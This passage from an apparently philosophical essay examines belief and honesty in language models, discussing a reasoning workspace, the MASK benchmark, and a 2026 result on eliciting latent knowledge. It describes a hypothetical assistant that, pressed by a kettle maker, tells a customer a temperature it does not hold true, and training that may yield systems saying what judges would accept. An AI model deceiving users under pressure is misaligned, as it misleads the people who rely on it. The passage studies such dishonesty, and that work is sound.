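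This is the best evidence here for something like access consciousness, since the same content is available for both report and reasoning. It also addresses one complaint about the Othello network, that its representation of the board guided only its moves. A functionalist who thinks endorsed contents should be widely available will find it encouraging. Overgaard and Salice would reply that availability isn't experience, and so isn't conscious judgement.

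But even a functionalist needs more evidence, because the engineer's colleague can also describe her supposition about the bridge and reason from it. "France" isn't a proposition, so nobody can hold it true. If the workspace did contain a proposition, researchers would still have to find out what the model does with the conclusions it draws from the proposition. If those conclusions guide the model's advice after the supposition has ended, that is evidence of endorsement.

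The workspace also can't be *necessary* for having a belief at a given moment. Most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the workspace, so Anna's assistant may give the boiling point of water without using it. The assistant may still believe the answer, just as Joan still has her beliefs about Venus when she falls asleep, provided that it could bring the information into its reasoning when a problem called for it.

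### Saying one thing under pressure and another when asked

Another test, the MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025), compares what a model says under pressure with what it says in answer to neutral questions. Suppose Anna's assistant says in a neutral setting that a kettle switches off at 95 degrees. The kettle's maker then instructs the assistant to reassure customers, and it tells one of them that the kettle reaches 100. The contrast suggests that the assistant told the customer something it doesn't hold true.

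Comparing the assistant's answers in the two settings is better than checking whether the customer got a true answer, because it separates dishonesty from error. If the assistant gives the same wrong temperature in both settings, it may just be mistaken. The comparison therefore suits any account on which people can assert what they don't believe, as the press officer does.

However, the method assumes that neutral answers show what the model holds true, which is the point at issue. If the assistant is only a character that the network plays, its neutral answers are part of the performance too, and the test has compared two characters. The pressure might also change what the model holds true. For example, if the maker's instructions include a convincing test report, the assistant could have revised its opinion about the kettle. Researchers could rule this out by asking it again in private,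 without the pressure but with the report still in the conversation.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, training a model with feedback on its behaviour can't guarantee that it will report what it holds true. The people or systems that judge the answers must be liable to make mistakes in some situations outside training, and the training method must not favour an honest system over one that performs equally well in training. The method may then produce a system that says what its judges would think is true. The result doesn't apply to training that uses information from inside the network, which they leave for future work.

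Their definition of honesty also uses a weak notion of belief. For a question about some quantity Y, such as who will win an election, an answer y is honest if and only if, for every other possible answer z,

P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = z | what the system observes)

where P gives the system's own degrees of confidence. An honest system thus gives its best guess. By this standard the canvasser is honest if she states flatly that Ortiz will win, since no other candidate seems more likely to her, even though she doesn't hold it true that he will.

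Friedl and colleagues represent an AI system's beliefs as a model of causes and effects, without trying to show that AI systems have beliefs. They assume that this model contains the same variables as the world the developers ask about, and that questions refer to these variables without ambiguity. Both assumptions could fail for a system that grouped liquids in a way no chemist or cook does. Anna might then ask it about water when nothing it holds true is about water in particular, and it would be hard to say which answer would be honest.
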